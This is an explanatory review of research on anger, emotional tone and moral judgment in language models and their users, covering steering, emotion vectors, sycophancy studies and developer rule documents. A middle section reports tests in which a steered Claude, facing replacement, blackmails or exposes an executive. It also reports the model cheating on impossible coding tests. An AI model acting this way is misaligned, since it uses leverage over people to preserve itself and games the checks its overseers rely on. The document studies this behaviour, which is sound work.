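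Several narrower tendencies fit the evidence better. One is a strong preference for equal treatment, which could explain both why models look lenient when they give the two patients the same chance of a kidney and why some look harsh when they punish players in the economic game for keeping just one point more than half. Another is strict adherence to a stated rule, which would favour the defendant or the prosecution depending on the precedent. Nobody has yet tested whether these tendencies explain the results across tasks.

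Omission bias and the tendency to answer "no" don't consistently make a model harsher or more lenient. Training a model to be more lenient might help a defendant whose apology would otherwise count against them. But it wouldn't stop a model from giving the café owner opposite advice about the manager depending on whether the owner asks "Should I dismiss them?" or "Should I keep them on?"

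## Does anger change a language model's judgment?

A model's advice can change with the wording of a question, and angry people word their questions differently from calm ones. Researchers can test whether the anger itself makes a difference by adapting the experiments on incidental anger. To do so, they need a way to make a language model angry, or at least act angry.

### Two ways to make a model angry

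The simpler way to make a model act angry is to ask it to. *Sparks of Rationality* used a prompt that told the model to pretend to be angry and listed things an angry person might say, such as that everything was getting under their skin. The researchers adjusted the strength of the anger by adding words like "highly".

The other way is steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which it updates at every layer of its network. The researchers compared these numbers for angry and neutral texts to find the direction in which anger shifts them. As the model wrote its answer, they then added some of that direction at two of its layers:

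new numbers = old numbers + β × anger direction

The direction has a length of 1, so the strength of the steering depends only on β. A steered model's prompt contains only the case, with no instruction to be angry.

The two methods lead to very different reasoning. The researchers describe prompting as producing thinking about emotion, and steering as producing emotional thinking. For example, Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was asked whether it would prefer $20 or $30. When prompted to be angry, it reasoned that an angry person would be too upset to care, and answered that it was indifferent. When steered towards anger, it chose the $30, and its reasoning included an irritable question about whether somebody was trying to get it to yell.

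A model prompted to be angry is therefore predicting what an angry person would do and then acting on that prediction, which can go badly wrong. The researchers asked a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between two actions. The first would certainly save one life. The second had a 25% chance of saving five lives and would otherwise save three, so it would always save more than the first. When prompted to be afraid, the model correctly calculated that the second action would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose the first because a frightened person might want certainty. When prompted to be angry, it chose the second.

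The strength of a prompted emotion is also hard to adjust. In tests with money, even a prompt for mild fear could make the model almost entirely stop gambling. Steering had more gradual effects, although a large enough steering strength (β) made the model's choices depend less on the payoffs.

Neither method quite matches the experiments psychologists run on people. Students who imagine an unfair employer don't know that the experimenter expects their anger to affect the next task, whereas a prompted model has the instruction in its prompt and may simply be following it. Steering avoids that problem, but a direction that separates angry texts from neutral ones may also pick up other features of angry writing, such as bluntness or sympathy for a victim.

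### Repeating the blame experiment

*Sparks of Rationality* used both methods to repeat the 1998 experiment in which an infuriating video made people more punitive towards careless defendants. The models read short cases about matters such as drunk driving, medical errors and lapses in workplace safety. In one, a used-car salesman sells a car he knows has a hidden defect, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. On a five-point scale, the models rated how far they agreed that the person should be blamed and, in a separate prompt, that the punishment should be severe. They answered each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, in case they favoured whichever came first.

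Anger made Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, recommend more severe punishment, as it had with people. Steering other models towards anger tended to increase both blame and recommended punishment when they reasoned step by step. With reasoning switched off, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. Versions of Olmo 3 responded weakly or inconsistently to angry prompts but became much harsher when steered towards anger.

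Reasoning can strengthen the effect of anger because a model builds each written step on the ones before, so an angry early step can influence everything that follows. In tests about gambling, the researchers steered only the written reasoning, not the final answer. The model's choices often changed in much the same way as when they steered both, so much of the influence seems to come through the reasoning. They did not report the same comparison for blame.

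These experiments reproduce the human result but don't show that it has the same cause. Ask and Pina's angry students wanted more punishment largely because they saw more intent. The models rated only blame and punishment, not intent, and there is little doubt about intent in a case like Dave's. A model might give the same answer as people simply because it has learned that angry people are harsh. The researchers altered the original cases so that models couldn't just recall them, but a model can learn the general finding without having seen a particular case.

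The experiment also didn't tell the models that anyone would check their answers, so it left out the remedy that worked in 1998, which was to make people expect to justify their judgments.

Qwen3-4B is a small model, with about four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest model in the study, a version of Llama 3.1, has 70 billion. The results show that anger can change a model's verdict when the facts stay the same, but they are weak evidence about how much it would change the advice of the much more capable systems the café employee is likely to consult.

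### Where models and angry people differ

Psychologists have also found that anger makes people rely more on stereotypes. To test whether it does the same to models, the researchers wrote cases with two facts suggesting guilt and two suggesting innocence, then added a detail about the accused person's role or record. In one case, a professor accuses a student of adding a section to an exam after getting it back, and the extra detail is that the student is on academic probation for missing deadlines. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much the models relied on such details.

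The researchers suggest that training may have taught models to ignore cues such as a record of missed deadlines. They also suggest that anger makes people think less carefully, whereas a reasoning model deliberates regardless. The first explanation fits the results better, because models that don't reason step by step also showed little sign of the effect, which deliberation can't explain. Missed deadlines are a fairly mild cue, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger effect for ethnicity or social class.

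Angry people recommend less public assistance for those in financial difficulty, but steering Qwen3-4B and several other models towards anger made them recommend more. The models judged cases such as a patient leaving hospital after pneumonia who needs $225 for home oxygen. Prompted anger had no clear effect on Qwen3-4B.

One possible explanation in *Sparks of Rationality* is that the anger direction mixes anger at a person with moral outrage or compassion. Someone outraged that a sick patient has to find $225 for oxygen would want the patient to get more help. The same mixture could explain why steered models punish more harshly, since outrage on behalf of victims can motivate both punishment and help. If so, the researchers may have induced something closer to outrage than to irritation left over from an unrelated event.

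### When the person being judged is angry

Describing the person being judged as angry is different from making the judge angry. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested the effect of the judged person's emotions, using 4,678 contested situations from the "Am I the Asshole" community. They had GPT-5.1 add a positive or negative emotion to each one. For example, a person buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter now did so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 1 to 7.

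Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They gave all four claims in a group the same emotion. The last two columns of the table show how often this reversed a model's ratings, so that it rated the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones.

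| | Average change with positive emotion | Average change with negative emotion | Order reversed by positive emotion | Order reversed by negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
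| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 | – | – |

Larger models' judgments generally changed less. But the average changes are small partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Remorse usually led models to judge behaviour more acceptable, while anger and disgust led them to judge it less acceptable. Excluding remorse moves Qwen3-30B's average change for negative emotions from +0.15 to −0.38.

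Anger lowered ratings most when the claim was reasonable, by 1.50 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.02 for Qwen3-30B. Negative emotions generally lowered the ratings of unreasonable claims by less, perhaps because those ratings had less room to fall. This is worrying for the café employee, because an angry message could make a fair demand for the missing tips look less justified, and might not make the model any harsher towards the manager.

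Saim and Jiang explain their results with a theory about how people use their own feelings as information in judgments. But the study did not induce feelings in the models, and the emotions belonged to the people they were judging. Those emotions can also be legitimate evidence. Some of the added phrases, such as "out of anger", gave a motive, and an act done out of anger may be less acceptable than the same act done out of compassion. Remorse suggests that someone recognises a wrong. A change in the rating is therefore not always an error, although a reversal of the order is harder to defend when all four claims contain the same emotion.

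The instructions told the models to consider how much the added emotions affected acceptability, which may have exaggerated the changes. Saim and Jiang also did not test an unemotional addition, such as the day of the week, to see how often any change in wording would reverse the order.

The comparison with people is weak too. Saim and Jiang conclude that humans don't show the systematic changes that models do, based on four people's ratings of 100 of the situations. When anger appeared in a situation, one person's ratings fell by an average of 1.1 points while another's rose by 0.6. That is good evidence that these raters had no shared rule about anger, but it doesn't show that emotion has no effect on people's ratings. On average, emotion changed GPT-5.1's ratings by about as much as it changed the four raters'.

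### Looking for anger inside Claude

Experiments that compare answers can't show whether a model uses anything like anger when nobody has put it there. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for it inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion, and told it never to name the emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and calculated a pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector:

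anger vector = average activity for anger stories − average activity across all emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text, which could otherwise have distorted the vectors.

The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported that Tylenol had relieved their pain. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the model was evidently detecting more than the user's mood.

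The "angry" vector became active when Claude recognised some harmful requests. One user described young, poorer players who spent heavily on a game of chance, and asked for features that would keep them engaged. The vector was active while Claude listed, in its written reasoning, the ways this would exploit vulnerable people. It was less active during the refusal, and less still when Claude offered to help with something else. In examples from the model's training, it was also active when Claude refused to design features meant to addict children.

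This resembles moral outrage more than personal anger, because the harm was to other people. But Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether weakening the vector would have made Claude comply. The anger may have contributed to the refusal, or it may only have accompanied a refusal that Claude would have given anyway.

### What stronger anger does

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering Claude with them in a blackmail scenario. Claude played Alex, an AI system that handles a company's emails. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that the scenario was a test.

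Without steering, Alex blackmailed Kyle in 22% of trials of one such scenario. As the researchers added anger, the rate rose until the added anger was about 2.5% of the usual size of the model's internal activity, then fell. At 10%, Alex angrily told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage over Kyle.

The fall in blackmail was therefore no improvement in Alex's conduct, because the furious Alex did the harm that a blackmailer only threatens, and got nothing for it. This fits the human research, in which anger makes people willing to hurt a wrongdoer even when doing so leaves them worse off. But Alex was itself threatened, so its anger was personal. The test also measured what Alex did rather than how much it blamed Kyle, so we can't infer from it whether an angry Claude would recommend a longer suspension for the café manager.

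Other emotions also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail, and less feeling did not always make it behave better. Adding calm at 5% brought blackmail down to zero, while adding desperation raised it to 72%. Reducing nervousness also made blackmail more common, because Alex became confident and expressed few moral doubts. In one transcript, it coolly argued that blackmailing Kyle was ethically justified. Some unease apparently helped restrain it, so if developers made an advisor completely untroubled, it might be worse at noticing when its recommendations go too far.

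### Anger that the words don't show

A reader can't always tell from a model's wording whether an emotion vector has influenced it. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they increased the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10%, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Yet in an example with added desperation, Claude's reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. Nobody has reported the same experiment for anger and blame, but anger could plausibly lead a model to recommend a harsher penalty in calm prose.

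The researchers also looked for anger that a situation implies but a speaker doesn't express. They generated dialogues in which a character had a reason to feel one emotion but displayed another, such as someone who misses out on a promotion and calmly praises the person who got it. The resulting "anger deflection" vector was active when people said things like "I am not angry" when they might well have been. It was very different from the ordinary anger vector, so the researchers think it represents the act of not showing anger rather than hidden anger itself.

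Claude usually replied calmly when users complained about its answers. The deflection vector was active in those replies, but the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described injustices to other people, such as a nurse who lost her career after reporting the abuse of patients, the deflection vector stayed inactive, and Claude did not hold back its negative reaction. Claude therefore seems to treat an insult to itself differently from a wrong to someone else. This interpretation is uncertain because the deflection vector was also active for some very positive messages, which the researchers couldn't explain.

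Training also affects which emotions are active. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model's activity just before each reply, with and without the training that turned it into an assistant. Training reduced high-energy states such as spite, stubbornness and exuberance, and increased quieter ones such as brooding and gloom. The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, which suggests that training reduced intense emotion in general and did not just teach the model to stay composed when provoked. Whether developers should train a model to stop expressing anger is a separate question, because that training could change the model's words without changing the internal pattern.

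Claude represents the two speakers' emotions separately, so a user's anger doesn't simply become the assistant's. The pattern for "the other person is angry" was most similar to the speaker's own patterns for feeling sorry, guilty and docile. When the researchers added it during a simple greeting, Claude apologised for upsetting the user. So if a furious employee influences Claude's verdict on the manager, it may be because Claude is trying to placate the employee, rather than because it has become angry too. Claude might still agree too readily that the manager deserves to be sacked.

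### What "functional" does and doesn't mean

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions, meaning that it sometimes behaves as a person with a certain emotion would, and that an internal representation of that emotion helps cause the behaviour. The steering experiments are good evidence for this causal role, because changing the representation changed what Claude did. The representation is not the only cause, though, and very strong steering can confuse a model, so the most extreme results are weaker evidence of how it normally behaves.

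The term doesn't imply that Claude feels anything. It also doesn't imply that the emotion belongs to Claude in particular, since the same vectors represent the anger of users and fictional characters. The researchers argue that even if Claude is only playing a role, whatever shapes the Assistant character also shapes the help people get.

Other research supports parts of this account. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues, who found similar patterns for emotions in language models and used them to change how often the models refused requests. *Sparks of Rationality* also found that steering open models towards anger could make their verdicts harsher. But outside researchers can't repeat the blackmail experiment on the same Claude model because they can't inspect its internal activity.

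Functional emotions do not seem to last the way human ones can, which matters for incidental anger. Someone who has argued with a phone company may stay angry for an hour, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood of this kind in Claude. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, although the researchers may have missed a more complicated way of storing a mood.

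Earlier emotion can still affect a model's reply, because the model has access to the whole conversation. In one test, users described an anniversary party in identical words, after saying that their marriage had been going either well or badly. The "happy" vector was less active just before Claude's reply if the marriage had been going badly. An employee's rant about a phone bill might also affect how a model interprets the tip ledger later in the same conversation. None of these experiments tested whether it does, although such a test would be the closest equivalent of the original experiments on people. If it does, the employee could avoid the effect by asking about the tips in a new conversation, as long as the system doesn't bring in memories of the old one.

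## How does an AI's emotional tone affect the people it advises?

An AI advisor's tone affects the café manager only through the people who ask for its advice, because the AI can't dismiss the manager or collect the missing tips itself. It could show anger at the theft or rebuke the employee for planning revenge. It could also acknowledge the employee's fury and help them calm down, or take their side and tell them they have done nothing wrong. One reply can do several of these things, but researchers have mostly tested them separately.

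### When the AI looks angry

*Anger Speaks Louder?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a sign of anger would affect people's moral judgments if the AI's words stayed the same. The study analysed 142 people's answers to four dilemmas, such as whether to save a hostage by paying guerrillas who will use the money for more violence. Participants first said whether an action was acceptable and how certain they were. An AI assistant then argued against whichever answer they gave, and they answered again. Some saw the argument in a plain speech bubble, while others saw it in an animated one designed to look angry or sad.

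On a scale from −3 to 3, answers moved towards the opposite view by an average of 0.34 points with the plain bubble, 0.45 with the sad one and 0.81 with the angry one. The angry bubble moved answers almost half a point more than the plain one. Between 9% and 18% of people changed their original decision, depending on the dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues regard this loss of certainty as a sign of open-mindedness. But people may also back down because someone seems angry with them, without having thought any harder. The researchers meant the anger to be directed at the violent people in the stories, but participants could easily have taken it personally, since the assistant was disagreeing with them. The signal was also faint, as people who saw the angry bubble only slightly agreed, on average, that the assistant seemed angry.

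Men reported that the angry assistant influenced their moral thinking more than women reported it did, while women reported more influence from the sad assistant than men did. The actual effect on certainty was the same for men and women, so asking people whether an AI's tone has swayed them is a poor way to find out.

An AI that is angry at the café manager would usually agree with the employee, but this assistant never did. Sharing the employee's anger might make the employee more certain instead of less.

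### Rebukes that fit the offence

An AI might also need to object to something the user wants to do. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, studied how harshly a robot should object. They showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint on how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds with a mild question, such as whether the student should really be asking, or with a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

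Viewers thought the rebuke was far too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and they liked the robot less afterwards. They may also have thought the mild question was not harsh enough for the student who asked about the wallet, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the question did not make the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of mildness.

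That advice makes sense if the aim is for people to like the robot. But the viewers were not the ones being rebuked, and the experiment did not test whether the rebuke would have stopped anyone. The robot's tone also did not change how wrong viewers thought either request was. Each viewer watched all four combinations of request and response, so they may have repeated their earlier ratings.

*Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) uses politeness theory to explain why rebukes are risky. Calling out a wrong makes the wrongdoer look bad in front of others and can seem like an attempt to control the wrongdoer. A chatbot's rebuke to an employee who is alone may be less humiliating than a rebuke in a staff meeting because nobody else sees it, but it can still feel controlling.

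Mildness also carries a risk, as Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) point out in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*. In earlier experiments by some of these researchers, a person told a robot to destroy a computer in a room with two computers, and the robot asked which one. People who read or watched this exchange became more likely to think destroying a computer was permissible. Similarly, if the employee wants help writing a false accusation against the manager and the AI asks only how long it should be, its calm reply may make the lie seem more acceptable.

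Zhu and colleagues argue that robots should sometimes issue rebukes that openly blame people, even when this is impolite. They draw on the Confucian idea that a good friend objects when you do wrong, because friends help each other become better people. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, notes that philosophers and psychologists disagree about shame. Much of the English-speaking tradition treats it as destructive, while Confucian thinkers associate it with moral development.

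The evidence that rebukes work is mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's refusals and displays of distress led people to abandon their instructions. They also cite research by Kronrod and colleagues, who found that blunt messages are more persuasive when people already agree that an issue is important, and polite ones when they don't. A rebuke may therefore be least effective with the people who most need persuading. An employee who already feels guilty about planning to lie to a manager might drop the plan after a sharp reply, while one who thinks the manager deserves it might just close the chat.

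### Calming an angry user

*AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a 2025 working paper in which Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih tested whether a chatbot can make people less angry. More than 1,200 people wrote about an incident at work that had angered them and rated their anger from 1 to 7. They then discussed it with a chatbot. For some, the chatbot began by acknowledging their feelings, saying it could see why the incident was so troubling and felt concerned too. The researchers also told some participants they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter. The table shows how far each group's anger fell.

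| | Feelings not acknowledged | Feelings acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew it was an AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Participants thought it was a human expert | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Acknowledging people's feelings reduced their anger by about a quarter of a point more, whether or not they knew they were talking to an AI. Believing the advisor was human made a slightly larger difference. Every participant had a conversation, so some of the drop in anger in all four groups may have come from time passing or from writing about the incident.

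The participants who received acknowledgement also thought the conversation had helped more. But feeling calmer doesn't necessarily improve people's judgment, and Li and Shih's results concern people's anger and their opinion of the conversation, not what they thought should happen to whoever had angered them. Calming down also doesn't settle the grievance that caused the anger. It might help an employee write a clear request for missing tips, but the employee loses money if they drop the matter instead.

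Encouraging people to be hostile towards a chatbot may not calm them. In *How Human Is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges asked people to improve ChatGPT's work by blaming it, praising it, expressing anger or staying neutral. The participants then replied to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile and disappointed emails than those who had praised it. The researchers report no difference from the neutral group, so praise may have made people kinder rather than blame making them harsher. Those who blamed the chatbot had also been told to do so, whereas an employee seeking advice would be complaining to it about someone else.

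People seem to like some emotion in a reply but disagree about how much. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, showed 51 people unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies to situations such as a promotion, a breakup or a conflict with a parent. The average satisfaction rating was 4.96 for the unemotional style, 7.98 for the moderate style and 7.96 for the deep style. Opinions of the deep style varied more, and some people found it exaggerated or artificial. The emotion in these replies was empathy, so we can't infer from the ratings whether people would like an AI that got angry on their behalf.

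### Taking the user's side

An AI can acknowledge that someone is upset without agreeing that they are right. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" community in which users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

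The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI, which approved of what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. On seven-point scales, people whose behaviour the AI approved of were about 1 point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose behaviour it disapproved of. Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour.

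The differences were larger in two experiments where people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. When participants also wrote a message to the other person in the story, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the difference.

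In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied tone as well as content. Some replies were warm and informal, while others made the same point in neutral, machine-like language. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The AI's position influenced people, and friendly wording did little to change that influence. With 804 participants, this experiment is some of the best evidence on tone so far, but it didn't test angry replies.

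Developers may find it hard to change an AI's tone without also changing the content of its advice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic.

The instructions for warmth in this 2025 paper were to validate the user's feelings but keep every fact the same. A developer who wants only a kinder tone may therefore also get a model that agrees too easily.

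Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their results can't show how much of the difference came from each. They had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, but the results could mean that people who are in the wrong benefit from disagreement, and that a neutral reply helps them little more than flattery does.

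Flattery may do more harm over time. In the same paper, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with an AI over three weeks or used no AI. Those with a sycophantic AI were afterwards slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

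Less willingness to repair a relationship isn't always bad. The employee has no reason to apologise for asking for stolen tips, and an AI is right to take their side about the theft. The danger is that it will also approve of whatever the employee does in response, such as humiliating the manager in front of customers.

### Do warnings help?

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning protects people from flattery. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw no label, some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of these warnings added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

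The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither clearly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit remains possible. For the shorter warning, the data are compatible with effects on both measures slightly above 0.15 standard deviations, the size the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter.

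Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change what people think of the AI when they stop to evaluate it, while flattery works by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce. If an AI's anger on a user's behalf also makes the user feel understood, labeling that anger as simulated might not weaken its influence either.

### How far can a chatbot move a moral verdict?

The experiments on sycophancy are mostly about how people judge themselves. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change how people judge others. They asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate on nine-point scales how immoral various acts were and how much punishment each deserved. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed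 four cases with a chatbot that tried to change their moral judgment, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 for immorality, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Among the 26 people with cases rated below 5, the average rating of those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately afterwards and to 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, the average rating of cases above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of cases discussed with the other chatbot hardly changed.

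The starting ratings make this result harder to interpret. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, even without persuasion. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this drift would look like persuasion. The comparison cases don't rule out this explanation, because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do rule it out, but randomly assigning the direction of persuasion would be a stronger test.

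The persuasive chatbot affected recommended punishment inconsistently. Its overall effect was modest immediately after the conversation and had disappeared two weeks later. In separate analyses, arguments for strictness increased recommended punishment only at the two-week follow-up, and arguments for leniency did not significantly change it. The chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, so these results fit the evidence that people judge wrongness and punishment partly on different grounds.

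Because people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, Teng and colleagues also conclude that these people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

The experiment also didn't test the case that matters most for outrage, in which a chatbot tries to make people judge an act more harshly when they already consider it seriously wrong. An AI that shared the employee's fury would do this, and the employee might have less reason to resist than someone whose opinion the AI was trying to reverse.

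### Trust and influence

Tone can affect how much people trust an advisor, but the right tone seems to depend on the stakes. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment on this that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao ran with 447 people in China. Participants first talked about stress with a chatbot that was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and competent. They then read its answer to a moral dilemma.

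Zhang and Zhao found that when nobody's life was at risk, people tended to trust a warm chatbot more than a competent one. In life-or-death cases, people attributed more moral agency to the competent chatbot, meaning they saw it as more able to make deliberate choices and be responsible for them. This was especially true when it recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. An indignant tone might similarly seem more fitting for a year of theft than for a few missing coins, but Zhang and Zhao did not test anger.

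Telling people that a moral judgment comes from an AI may not make it less influential. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read replies that the researchers attributed either to a person or to an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less and thought its replies were worse, but its approval or disapproval influenced them about as much as the supposed person's did.

How much people trust an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them. The angry speech bubbles made people less certain without changing their trust in the assistant, while warnings about sycophancy reduced trust but did not clearly reduce the effects of sycophancy. A developer who checked only whether users trusted an indignant assistant could miss a change in their decisions.

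Whether an advisor seems objective may matter more than its tone. People who saw the advisor as more objective were more strongly affected by its flattery, and participants often described sycophantic models as fair or honest. A calm tone could in principle make a biased verdict more persuasive by making it seem impartial, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment the neutral style was no more persuasive than the warm one.

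### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary how outraged an AI advisor sounds and then measure the punishment its users choose. Such a study could describe the café theft and ask people how many days' suspension the manager deserves, before and after they consult an AI. Every version of the AI would give the same facts and recommend the same penalty. One would use plain language, another would calmly call the theft a serious wrong, and a third would say the same thing with obvious indignation.

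The calm condemnation is needed because users can also infer from outrage how serious the advisor thinks the wrong is. If calm and indignant condemnation lengthened suspensions equally, users would probably be responding to the advisor's opinion. If only the indignant version did, the anger itself would be the more likely cause.

The researchers should include several cases, from a few stolen coins to a year's tips. They could then see whether outrage made all the suspensions longer, reduced the difference between those for minor and serious thefts, or made users disagree more. Some cases should leave the manager's intentions unclear, since anger seems to affect people's judgments most when the evidence is ambiguous. The researchers could also make some participants angry beforehand, and assign some the role of the employee and others that of the owner, because indignation might make an employee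 angrier but help an owner see that the theft is serious.

Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Groups of 50 would reliably reveal only differences of more than half a standard deviation. Choosing a suspension for an imaginary manager also costs participants nothing. In a second stage, they could hear from a calm or an indignant AI, then choose whether to pay part of their own fee to punish a real player who had kept someone else's money.

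## What do developers ask of models that meet wrongdoing?

Without results from such an experiment, developers have had to decide how their models should talk about wrongdoing. The most detailed public rules are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec, rewritten on October 29, 2026. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, so the documents are better evidence of what developers want than of how a model will respond to the café employee.

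### Tone and moral judgment

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to lecture or moralise when nobody has asked, or to assume bad intentions on thin evidence. On contested political and moral questions, it wants Claude to use neutral language and not volunteer opinions, as a judge or mediator would. But it also rejects false balance. Hardly anyone defends stealing tips, and the employee has asked how bad it is, so Claude can say plainly that it is wrong. The warning about thin evidence matters more if the employee's only evidence is an unexplained shortfall in the ledger.

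Anthropic wants Claude to be able to express any functional emotions it has in appropriate contexts, and especially doesn't want Claude to routinely mask its internal states, including negative ones. It also expects Claude to adjust what it shows to the setting, as a good professional would, and often to be patient and composed. The constitution has no separate rule for anger, so it leaves open whether a year of stolen tips is an appropriate context. An accountant who discovered the theft might tell the staff it was appalling, but probably wouldn't shout.

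*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules from its current Model Spec and built the document around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. The model can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, which in the café would include the manager.

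Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that GPT's style should now depend more on what users prefer, so an employee who asks for an indignant reply could probably get one, as long as the indignation doesn't change the facts or the recommendation. That condition may be hard to meet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI removed guidance about kindness and loving humanity as though it were only about style. Training models to be warm has been linked to sycophancy, which gives this objection some support.

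The anger discussed in the new Model Spec is the user's. OpenAI gives the example that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". GPT can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will decide as a decision the user has made. If the employee wants to send the manager a furious message, GPT can ask whether they would still want to send it tomorrow, but it shouldn't quietly write a milder one. None of the changes that OpenAI announced in October concerns anger on GPT's part.

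Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. These priorities limit what a model may do about the manager, but leave open how it should sound when it condemns the theft. Google and Meta also publish policies for their assistants, but these mostly cover what kinds of content a model may produce.

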